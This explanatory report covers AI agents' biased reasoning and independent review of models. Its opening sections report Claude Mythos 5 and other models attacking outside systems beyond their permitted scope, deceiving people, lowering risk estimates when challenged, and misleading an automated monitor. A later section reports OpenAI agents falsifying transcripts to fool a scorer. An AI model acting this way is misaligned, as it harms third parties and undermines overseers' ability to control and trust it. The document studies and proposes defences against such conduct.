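To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all, Anthropic gave separate instances of the model one piece of evidence from the run at a time, each a system's response to one of the model's actions. The researchers did the same for the internal research model, using only evidence from when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

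| How the model classified the evidence | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Real, when shown separately | 79 percent | 66 percent |
| Real, during the run | 1 percent | 31 percent |
| Simulated, during the run | 72 percent | 38 percent |
| Ambiguous or no view, during the run | 27 percent | 31 percent |

These comparisons are not exactly equivalent, because the researchers asked the separate instances directly whether the evidence was real, while the figures for the run come from the model's unprompted remarks. For Mythos 5, however, the cases where it made no such remark explain only part of the gap. When it did state a view in its reasoning during the run, it called the evidence simulated about 98 percent of the time.

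The models also had a legitimate reason to lean towards a simulation, because the instructions said that there was no internet access. Suppose those instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each realistic sign was twice as likely on the real internet. After one sign, the odds would still be 99 to 2 in favour of a simulation, but after seven they would be 99 to 128, slightly in favour of the real internet. In practice it would take more than seven signs, because a good simulation would contain many realistic signs at once. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, and its stated view moved towards a simulation.

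The researchers measured this change by pausing the recorded run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, it accepted that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400.

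Late in the run, the test software replaced the long conversation with a summary, and the share then rose to about 40 percent. This suggests that the accumulated history had been lowering the share. The one earlier summary had no such effect, so shortening the history does not reliably restore a model's judgement.

The research model had better grounds for doubt, because some signs did point to a simulation, such as replies that sometimes arrived implausibly fast. When the researchers replayed its deliberations, it still made the same mistake 75 percent of the time, concluding that the internet was simulated. When they told it that it had been explaining away the evidence and asked whether this was biased, it always at least partly agreed. The question was leading, so these answers are weaker evidence than the replays.

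### Challenges and reminders

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

In one exchange, the model estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 to 2 percent, or less. The question contained no new information about the target.

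A change of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose that finding the secret gains 1 point and attacking a real company loses 50 points. The attack is then worthwhile in expectation only if the chance that the target is real is below 2 percent, so the plan fails at 5 percent and passes at 1 percent. The server agent made the same kind of change when it lowered its estimate of the chance of an audit from 10 percent to 2 percent. The right response to the challenge was to find out whether the target was real, but Mythos 5 never tested this systematically after reaching the internet.

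The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise).

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers placed the reminder at different distances before points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions, then let the model continue.

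| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 55 percent |
| 2 | 45 percent |
| 3 | 40 percent |
| No reminder | 0 percent |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. Those turns came from the original run, so the model saw a record of itself receiving the reminder and carrying on as before. It may have inferred from this that the reminder, though a plain instruction, did not forbid what it was doing. The research model and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

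### How far to trust the analysis

Each of the methods has a weakness. A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its actions, and its answers change with the wording of the question. A replay starts from a run that already contains harmful behaviour, and in longer replays another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses. Language models also graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every grade.

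Some tools are meant to turn a model's internal activity into words. For 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one of these tools gave a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tools can invent such descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive.

Anthropic was evaluating its own models. Self-interest is unlikely to explain the change between July and September, because it made those models look worse. But the company has more to gain from its finding that newer models behave better.

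Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks from September, with an option to extend, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's other recent work on Anthropic deals with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report Anthropic wrote in August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

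### Lower rates in later models

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only way to succeed was to go outside the permitted scope. It ran each model many times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. In a separate set of twelve scenarios, a language model scored how biased each model's reasoning was, from 1 (least biased) to 10.

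| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Median score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 percent | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 1 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But Opus 4.7, an older model, took severely harmful actions less often than either, even though its reasoning was more biased. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an exception rather than part of a steady improvement, and biased reasoning alone does not determine how much harm a model does. The researchers also chose scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other models had shown biased reasoning, which could make any model not used in that selection look better by comparison.

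In every harmful run, the model's reasoning had treated something as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as fake, but in 24 percent of its harmful runs it treated the computer systems as real and the people it met as bots or actors. The environment was simulated, so a model that concluded this was right, and its behaviour there may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

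XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models do better.

Replays of the original incidents also gave mixed results. At the point where the original model had started its harmful course, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75 to 85 percent of replays. Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never in the research model's. When asked, both newer models nearly always acknowledged that the recorded reasoning was biased. However, they were judging another model's actions, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are often less lenient toward actions that aren't their own.

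In each incident, the model that produced the original run was the least likely, or nearly the least likely, to hold back. Self-attribution bias could explain this pattern, but the choice of runs could also explain it, because Anthropic replayed moments when that model had gone ahead.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it helped to include impossible tasks in training and reward the model only for accepting that it could not finish them. Starting from the same halfway point in training, a version of Mythos 5 given more of these tasks reached an average bias score of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

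### Bias, momentum or rationalisation

"Bias" is the most cautious term because it means only that the errors lean one way. It fits the self-attribution experiments and the Claude incidents equally well. An honest mistake could explain why Mythos 5 first treated the internet as simulated, but not why the model grew more certain of this as evidence against it accumulated.

"Momentum" adds another cause, a model's tendency to continue what it has been doing. The fading reminder is the clearest evidence for this, but another experiment also supports it. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without them. If a mistaken belief had been driving the action,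 weakening the belief should have made the action less common.

Momentum cannot be the whole explanation, because some kinds of information did stop the models. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route whenever the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real and mostly ignored further signs of it. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system from 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When its instructions had offered a way to end the task without penalty, the research model always gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

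Several of the exchanges fit the description of rationalisation, which means constructing reasons for something one is already set on doing. The researchers asked the research model 300 times whether it would carry on if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 answers but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of answers that it had permission to attack the company, but when the researchers asked who had given it, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

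The same habit can mislead others, since Mythos 5's written reasoning also persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that its actions were harmless.

Rationalisation therefore fits the Claude incidents best, with momentum as part of the cause. This need not mean that the models knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, though some of its answers contradicted one another and cannot all have been honest. The evidence most clearly supports the unconscious favour described earlier, in which the model does not recognise at any step of its reasoning that the convenient figure is wrong.

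The self-attribution experiments support only the weaker term, "bias". A model could rate its own code higher without constructing an argument for it, and more room to reason made no consistent difference. Khullar and colleagues also warn against reading too much intent into this leniency. A model can approve its own harmful action without any plan to escape oversight, even though the approval may look like collusion with itself.

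## What has made outside review of models work or fail

A reviewer with no attachment to a plan can still miss its faults, or find them and be ignored. Both have happened with outside reviews of economic models. Whether a review worked has depended on what the reviewers could see and what they could make the modeller do.

### One country in the data

In April 2024 the journal *Nature* published a study of climate damage by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Using data on past weather and economic output in regions around the world, they estimated that climate change would make world income 19 percent lower by 2050 than it would otherwise be, even if emissions immediately fell sharply. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62 percent by 2100, about three times earlier estimates.

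The journal's peer reviewers had doubts. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* quotes one who found the explanations fairly convincing but had "a hard time in believing the results". The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the fault by removing one country at a time and recalculating. Most countries made little difference, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent, and the loss in 2050 from 19 to 6 percent. In the data, Uzbek output fell by almost 90 percent in 2000, while in the World Bank's figures the country's yearly growth over four decades ranged from −0.2 to 7.7 percent.

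One small country can matter this much because the usual way to fit an equation is to minimise the squared errors. A fall of 90 percent adds 900 times as much to a sum of squares as a fall of 3 percent, so a few extreme figures can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 were wrong because the currency conversion used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for differences in prices. The later figures came from another source, so output seemed to collapse where the two sets met.

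Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, raised a separate problem, which is that the study understated its uncertainty. Regions in the same country often boom and slump together, so a hundred of them do not supply a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If each region's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average over n regions has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

With 100 regions and no correlation, the typical error of the average is 0.1σ. With a correlation of only 0.2, it rises to 0.46σ, about the same as with five independent regions. Schötz found that the study's results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

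The authors corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures calculated across two data sources, added a control for long-run economic trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their mid-century estimate became 17 percent, and the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. *Nature* judged these changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that they and the institute take full responsibility for the oversight and will submit a new version.

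Neither critic accepts that the revision settles the matter. Hsiang objects that the authors changed the study's set-up and again got nearly the same answer. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correction still ignores strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors reply that each change responded to a criticism, that the correlations fade with distance, and that they also show results with other cut-offs. The added control may well be an improvement, but the authors chose it after learning that the original result depended on bad data, so the new figure needs testing by someone who did not choose the control.

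According to PIK (2025), the three main conclusions still stand: climate change does substantial economic damage, this damage outweighs the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and it falls hardest on poor countries that have contributed least to climate change. Other studies, including work by the critics, also support the conclusion that the damage is substantial.

The second conclusion is less secure. In the original study, the damage by mid-century was six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. If the damage were 6 percent of income instead of 19, it would still be about twice that cost. But according to the same study, high and low emissions lead to different outcomes only after mid-century. Most of the damage before then would occur with or without the cuts, so it appears in both V(a) and V(b) and cancels out. Correcting the Uzbek data does not fix this problem with the baseline.

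### Why the retraction took almost twenty months

The data and code were public, so outsiders could find the error quickly. Getting anyone to act on it took much longer. The dates in the table come from the NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors, and from the political scientist Pielke's timeline in *Too Big to Fail*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | *Nature* publishes the study |
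| 8 May 2024 | Schötz submits a critique to the journal |
| 16 September 2024 | Hsiang's team submits a critique |
| 5 November 2024 | The NGFS publishes climate scenarios that use the study |
| 6 November 2024 | *Nature* adds a public warning to the paper |
| 6 and 13 August 2025 | *Nature* publishes the two critiques |
| 3 December 2025 | The authors retract the paper |

The error therefore got through peer review and stayed in the published paper for almost 16 months before the journal's readers learned of it. *Nature* issued a correction in July 2024, but only for some figures printed as decimals instead of percentage points.

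Because the revised analysis appeared on the same day as the first critique, Pielke suspects that the journal held back the critiques until the authors had a replacement ready. The timing doesn't prove this, since journals normally let authors prepare a reply. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* is more favorable to the journal, arguing that most others would have settled for a correction. Both could be right, since the journal may have applied a high standard but taken too long to do so.

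The delay mattered because banks and governments were using the result. NGFS scenarios are a standard tool for helping central banks judge financial risks from climate change. The previous scenarios projected that climate damage would cost the world 2 to 5 percent of output in 2050. NGFS (2024) raised this to between 7 and 15 percent with the new damage function. Hsiang's team had sent its critique to the journal seven weeks before the new scenarios came out, but the people using them could not read it.

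After the critiques appeared, NGFS (2024) carried a notice telling users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was the authors' own assessment, and no journal had yet reviewed the revision. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to bear it in mind and stressed that the scenarios are not forecasts, but kept the scenarios in place. The network had already described other limits of its damage estimates, and it has since set up an independent scientific committee. It promised an updated method by the end of 2026, but its list of publications included no replacement as of 19 October.

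Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, had also criticised the damage function in December 2024. Banks could face stricter rules if supervisors expect larger climate losses, so his employer had a stake in the answer, but others could still check his argument. He pointed out that a temperature change affected growth as much seven years later as in the year it happened, and that adding up these delayed effects produced most of the damage. He also estimated that confirming the Uzbek problem would have taken about a day. The outsiders in this case could see almost everything, but they could not make the journal publish sooner or the central banks stop using the number.

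### Forecasters outside the finance ministry

Independent fiscal institutions often have more power than that, because the law gives them a place in the budget process. They are public bodies, separate from the finance ministry, that examine a government's economic and budget forecasts. The weakest can only comment. Others must endorse a forecast before the government can use it, and the strongest produce the forecast themselves. Since 2013, euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed.

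Official forecasts were generally too optimistic in the 33 countries Frankel compared, but Chile's were not, even in booms. Chile has outside experts estimate the long-run price of copper and the trend of output, and the government uses their figures to work out how much its budget rule lets it spend. Frankel and Schreger found that the bias was also smaller in euro countries where an independent institution supplied budget forecasts. Governments willing to give up control of their forecasts may have been more careful anyway, so the institutions may not explain all of the difference, but Chile's experts did take over the figures that a government would be most tempted to inflate.

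Britain's experience shows more clearly which powers matter for outside reviewers. Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the official forecasts, so a chancellor can't meet a borrowing target by assuming higher growth. In September 2022 the government announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast. Investors sold British government bonds heavily, and ministers soon reversed most of the cuts. A 2024 law requires the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government announces very large measures without asking for one.

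The OBR also depends on the government for information. After the 2024 election, it reviewed its forecast for the March budget and found that the Treasury had known of about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' spending and had not told the OBR. The OBR had a legal right to the information, but that right is hard to use when a reviewer doesn't know what to ask for.

The OBR has another blind spot because it must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, not on what it thinks ministers will really do. From 2011, successive chancellors planned for fuel duty to rise with inflation and then cancelled each rise. The OBR pointed this out repeatedly but had to keep counting the revenue in its forecasts.

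Independence did not prevent the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) from making an honest error about productivity. After the financial crisis, it expected growth in output per hour to return to near its old rate, as many other economists did, but for years growth fell short. The OBR had no electoral reason to be optimistic, but it was working from the same history and much the same economics as the Treasury.

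A fiscal institution's formal powers are also of little use if the government it reviews can end its funding. Hungary's fiscal council criticised the government's budget plans in 2010, and by the end of the year the government had cut off the money for the council's staff.

### Effective challenge inside a bank

Banks use far more models than any outside body could examine, so American regulators have relied partly on reviewers inside the banks. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve said this depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer lacks the right incentive if their bonus depends on the model being approved, and lacks influence if the traders can overrule them.

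JPMorgan Chase had such a review process when it suffered one of the best-known model failures. In January 2012 the bank adopted a new model for a portfolio that its investment office ran from London. The new model roughly halved the reported risk while the office was exceeding its limit. The portfolio went on to lose more than $6 billion.

The bank's own inquiry found that an employee of the investment office had built the model, and that it relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when the designer had meant to divide by their average. This halved the result and made prices look steadier than they were. The bank's model reviewers approved the model after limited testing, under pressure from the office to finish quickly. They were competent to find a wrong formula but lacked the time and standing to hold up a model that the business wanted.

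In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which it now says requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It still recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes and watching for errors that several models share. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

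The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already told small banks that they need not validate their models every year. There is a reasonable case for relaxing the rules, since a yearly review of a minor model can become paperwork, and the regulators put more weight on the rigour of a review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. However, the JPMorgan reviewers needed a firm rule to point to when the investment office pressed them, and advice that a bank may ignore gives reviewers less support.

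The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to decide for itself how to control them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of these systems.

### Inspectors, backtests and floors

Supervisors can do more than issue guidance when a bank needs their permission to use a model. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 inspections of the models that 65 large euro-area banks used to calculate their capital requirements. Its inspectors had access to the underlying data and the staff who had built the models. They found more than 5,000 shortcomings and could order repairs, limit a model's use or add to its results. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, by about €275 billion,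 or 12 percent for the models under review. At a minimum requirement of 8 percent, the banks needed about €22 billion more capital.

The size of the correction shows how valuable a second review can be, but supervisors had originally approved many of these models. The German banks that underestimated defaults had also had their models approved. Inspectors can check whether a method is sound and the data complete, and still miss a bias towards low estimates spread across thousands of separate judgements.

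A review can also examine the wrong risk. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the credit models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank then expected to need less capital and raised its dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The immediate cause was that the bank could no longer renew its short-term borrowing, a risk its credit models did not cover.

Backtests, which compare past forecasts with what happened, leave less to an inspector's judgement. Under rules dating from 1996, a bank's capital requirement was 3 times the one-in-a-hundred trading loss it reported. The multiplier stayed at 3 if losses exceeded the reported figure no more than four times in 250 trading days. It rose with the fifth such loss and reached 4 at the tenth.

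Any such test will sometimes flag an accurate model and miss an inaccurate one. An accurate model has an 11 percent chance of five or more excesses in a year, while a model that is exceeded twice as often as it should be has a 44 percent chance of four or fewer. The penalty was also weak. Suppose a bank's honest figure is €10 million, which requires €30 million of capital, and it reports €8.5 million instead. If returns follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure about six times a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.5 and the requirement to €29.75 million. The penalty cancels almost all of the gain, but only after the excesses have happened, and it leaves the bank no worse off than if it had been honest, so a bank that badly needs capital this quarter may still underreport.

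Regulators have therefore added limits that don't rely on the bank's model. One is the output floor, which they agreed internationally in 2017:

requirement = the larger of (the model's figure) and (0.725 × the standard figure)

The standard figure comes from fixed weights that regulators set for each type of loan. If that figure is €80 million, the floor is €58 million, and a bank whose model produces €50 million must hold €58 million. Lowering the model's estimate further would not reduce the amount the bank must hold. A bank whose model produces €70 million still has a reason to lower its estimate, but only to €58 million.

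The standard weights contain errors of their own. European rules let banks treat euro-area governments' bonds as free of risk, yet in 2012 Greece imposed heavy losses on its bondholders. A leverage limit avoids this problem by ignoring risk. The international minimum is capital equal to 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, so a bank needs €30 million of capital for €1 billion of assets, whether they are government bonds or loans to start-ups. A bank at the limit can therefore swap safe assets for risky ones without needing more capital under that rule, which is why regulators use it alongside risk-based requirements. These limits reduce the harm that an undiscovered error in a model can do and the reward for introducing one, but they don't help find the error.

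### When agreement is weak evidence

Reviewers often compare a model with similar models. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, published a study in which 32 banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. Moving a bank's estimates to the middle of the group would have changed its capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points. This kind of comparison exposes a bank whose estimates are far from the others. But if most banks are too optimistic, the middle of the group is too optimistic as well, and an accurate bank looks wrong.

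The formula for Schötz's regions also applies to models. Suppose three models each have a typical error of 10, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.75 because their builders used the same data. Averaging the three reduces the typical error only to 9.1, compared with 5.8 if they were independent. Yet their results will typically differ from one another much less than from the truth, so the group looks more reliable than it is.

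The NGFS scenarios had an extreme form of this problem. The network ran three integrated assessment models from different research groups but used the Kotz study for long-term climate damage in all of them, so agreement between the three could not have revealed the error in the study's Uzbek data.

Shared expectations can have a similar effect on reviewers. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Pielke (2025) quotes Lint Barrage, who developed DICE-2023 with Nordhaus, warning that some audiences seem to expect large estimates of climate damage. The *Nature* reviewer who found the figures hard to believe had resisted that expectation, but called the doubt purely subjective and did not test it by removing one country at a time from the data.

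Many models can't be checked against real outcomes early on. Suppose a bank estimates the yearly chance of default at 0.5 percent when the truth is 1 percent. A reviewer who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this error, while wrongly flagging only 5 percent of accurate banks, needs to observe about 1,600 borrowers for a year. For a bank with 100 large corporate borrowers, that would take 16 years, and longer in practice because defaults cluster during recessions.

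Nobody had to wait for the climate damage of 2050 to find the Uzbek error, because it was in historical records. The choice of equation is harder to check. Hopper cites a study that tried 800 plausible versions of the damage equation, and their projections ranged from large losses from warming to large gains.

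## What independent review of an agent's simulation would require

The economists who found the Uzbek error had public data and no deadline. Someone reviewing the server agent's plan to delete old access logs would have to finish before tonight's backup, and the agent may propose dozens of other plans the same day. The failures described so far suggest that this reviewer would need eight things.

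### A separate conversation and a different world model

The reviewer should start in a new conversation, because models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues consider this failure relatively easy to avoid, because the developer can copy the action and its history into a new context. But a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler to build, and it costs less because the model can reuse its processing of the earlier text.

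The reviewer in the new conversation should also estimate the risk before reading the agent's reasons, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. In the server example, the reviewer should first look at the delete command, the files and the company's contracts, and write down its estimate. It can then read the agent's reasons, which may include something it missed.

Starting a new conversation does not fill gaps in a model's knowledge, so the reviewer also needs a different world model, preferably one based on different evidence. A count of how often auditors have asked this company for old logs would probably help more than a second language model trained on much the same text. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use, so the reviewer can't just pick a certified one.

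### Recorded assumptions, rival assumptions and raw evidence

An agent that sees its plan fail at a 10 percent audit risk can lower its estimate to 2 percent. To prevent this, it should record its assumptions before it sees any result, including the time horizon, the baseline, the value of each outcome, the estimated risks and the list of plans under comparison. If the agent later learns something that justifies a change, such as that a contract has expired, the reviewer should see both figures and the reason for the change.

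The agent must not be able to edit this record. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts. A reviewer who relied on those transcripts would have read about commands that never ran. The falsifications METR saw were small trials, and the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not human investigators.

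A figure recorded early can still be wrong, so the reviewer should also see the result under different assumptions. The table shows the expected cost of three plans for the server, discounted at 3.5 percent.

| Chance of an audit | Cost of a failed audit | Delete the logs | Rent more storage | Archive the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | £20,000 | £1,867 | £500 | £60 |
| 10 percent | £5,000 | £467 | £500 | £60 |
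| 2 percent | £20,000 | £373 | £500 | £60 |
| 2 percent | £5,000 | £93 | £500 | £60 |

Archiving is the cheapest plan in every row, so a reviewer can approve it without settling the dispute about audits. With a £20,000 loss, deletion would be cheaper only if the chance of an audit were below about 0.3 percent. A reviewer who compared only deletion and renting storage would have to decide which assumptions to believe, because deletion is cheaper than renting in only three of the four rows. The horizon still matters, and the reviewer could set it by checking how long the contracts require the company to keep its logs.

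All these figures depend on the agent describing the logs correctly. If it calls them "old temporary files", the reviewer needs permission to open the folder, search for other copies and read the contracts to check that description. Direct access to evidence can also reveal things that nobody tried to hide. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the Claude incidents. The company found the transcripts containing the fourth only while assembling material to share with METR.

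### Backtests, refusals and fixed limits

A backtest would compare the agent's forecasts for completed actions with what happened. Suppose the agent puts the audit risk at 2 percent and the true risk is 10 percent. A reviewer needs about 54 past deletions, each followed for two years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this error while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of accurate agents. A company with one server will never have that many, but a developer whose agent works for hundreds of companies might. The reviewer can check forecasts about free disk space the next morning, but their accuracy is little evidence that the agent's audit forecasts are accurate.

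Developers can also backtest the reviewer. OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying a small set of past tasks in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The monitor caught considerably more of those actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. All the tasks had gone wrong, so the replay could not show how often the monitor would interrupt good work. The reviewer's test cases should also include the agent's own actions, because self-attribution bias may not appear when the reviewer judges another model's work.

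A reviewer who finds a fault needs the power to refuse the plan. In the office tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, only forecasts that could block an action made every agent safer. Bank regulators likewise say that effective challenge requires influence. But an agent can get past a veto by trying repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly passes a harmful plan one time in ten and its errors are independent, an agent allowed five attempts has a 41 percent chance of getting the plan through. The agent should resubmit a refused plan only with a real change or new evidence, and the reviewer should see the earlier refusals.

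Finally, some irreversible actions should be off limits regardless of the forecast, just as a capital floor applies to a bank regardless of what its model calculates. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the risk when challenged, and a rule that depends on such an estimate will weaken when the estimate falls. For the server, the company could forbid the agent to destroy the only copy of any record, and enforce this by denying the agent's account permission to delete from the log folder.

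A rule like this will sometimes block a sensible action. For example, privacy law may require the company to erase the personal information in access logs, and a person would then have to authorise the deletion. The rule also depends on knowing whether another copy exists, which is easier to establish than the chance of an audit in two years because someone can check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Two research programmes would build some of this separation into AI systems themselves. David Dalrymple and colleagues described the first in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines what counts as acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. One form of the resulting guarantee is

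P(φ holds | M) ≥ 1 − ε

where φ is the specification, M is the world model and ε is the largest acceptable chance of a violation.

For the server, φ could be "for the next seven years, at least one readable copy of every access log exists". M would describe the disks, the archive and the effect of each command. The verifier would examine every situation the plan could lead to according to M, and would reject the deletion immediately. It would also reject an archiving plan that deleted the originals before confirming that the copies were readable, because the transfer might fail. If the agent checked the copies first, the plan would pass, provided that M included no archive failures.

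This version doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of an audit, which removes the figure the agent had the most incentive to adjust. M must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. Where feasible, it must also allow for more possibilities than could really occur. A cautious M would include the possibility that any single archive fails, so the agent would need two. The framework also permits several world models, so the verifier could require a plan to pass under all of them.

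The guarantee is only as good as the world model, however. If there is a chance q that M is wrong in a way that matters, the most that anyone can promise is

P(φ holds) ≥ (1 − q)(1 − ε)

With q at 5 percent and ε at 0.1 percent, this is 94.9 percent, and reducing ε to zero raises it only to 95 percent. A more rigorous verifier adds little when the model is the larger source of doubt, and estimating q takes the kind of judgement the proof was meant to replace.

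People can also dispute the specification. A security officer may want the logs kept for seven years, and a privacy officer may want them deleted after one. A verifier can check a plan against either requirement but cannot choose between them.

Engineers already verify small, well-defined pieces of software in this way, and a file store is a reasonable candidate. The behaviour of auditors, customers or rival firms is much harder to write down. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA began funding work on the approach, under Dalrymple's direction. World models that agents can both learn and formally check are still a vision in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which points to progress on parts of the problem, such as measuring how much accuracy a simplified model loses. Yu reviews the literature in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) and concludes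 that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, scoring or the way the system carries out actions.

### Scientist AI

The second programme is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would train an AI system to explain observations and answer questions, without giving it goals to pursue in the world. It would keep several theories that fit the evidence and weigh them by probability:

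P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T), summed over the theories T

where a is the proposed action and D is the evidence.

Suppose there are two theories about the server. Under one, the folder holds the only copy of logs that a contract protects, and deleting them has a 24 percent chance of causing harm. Under the other, the logs are duplicates and the chance is 1 percent. If, given the evidence, the first theory is 40 percent likely and the second 60 percent, the overall chance of harm is 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 1, or 10.2 percent. An agent that adopted the more likely theory and ignored the other would report 1 percent.

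As a guardrail, the system would block or replace any action whose risk exceeded a threshold. It could also examine an agent during training, suggest changes and invent difficult test cases. Unlike an agent judging its own plans, the system is not rewarded for completing tasks, so its training does not favor optimistic forecasts. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to learn whether such a guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would also require limits on how developers build the agent.

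Someone still has to define harm, choose the threshold and decide how plausible each theory was before the evidence came in. A 5 percent threshold stops the deletion, but a 15 percent threshold allows it. Even if the threshold for each action is low, the total risk can be high. An agent that takes 100 independent actions, each with a 1 percent chance of harm, has a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once.

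Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The predictive guardrails that Zhao and colleagues tested use a similar arrangement with ordinary language models, which often missed risks more than one action ahead. A system that forecasts without acting avoids a conflict of interest, but it still has to learn to forecast well.

### How often different models make the same mistake

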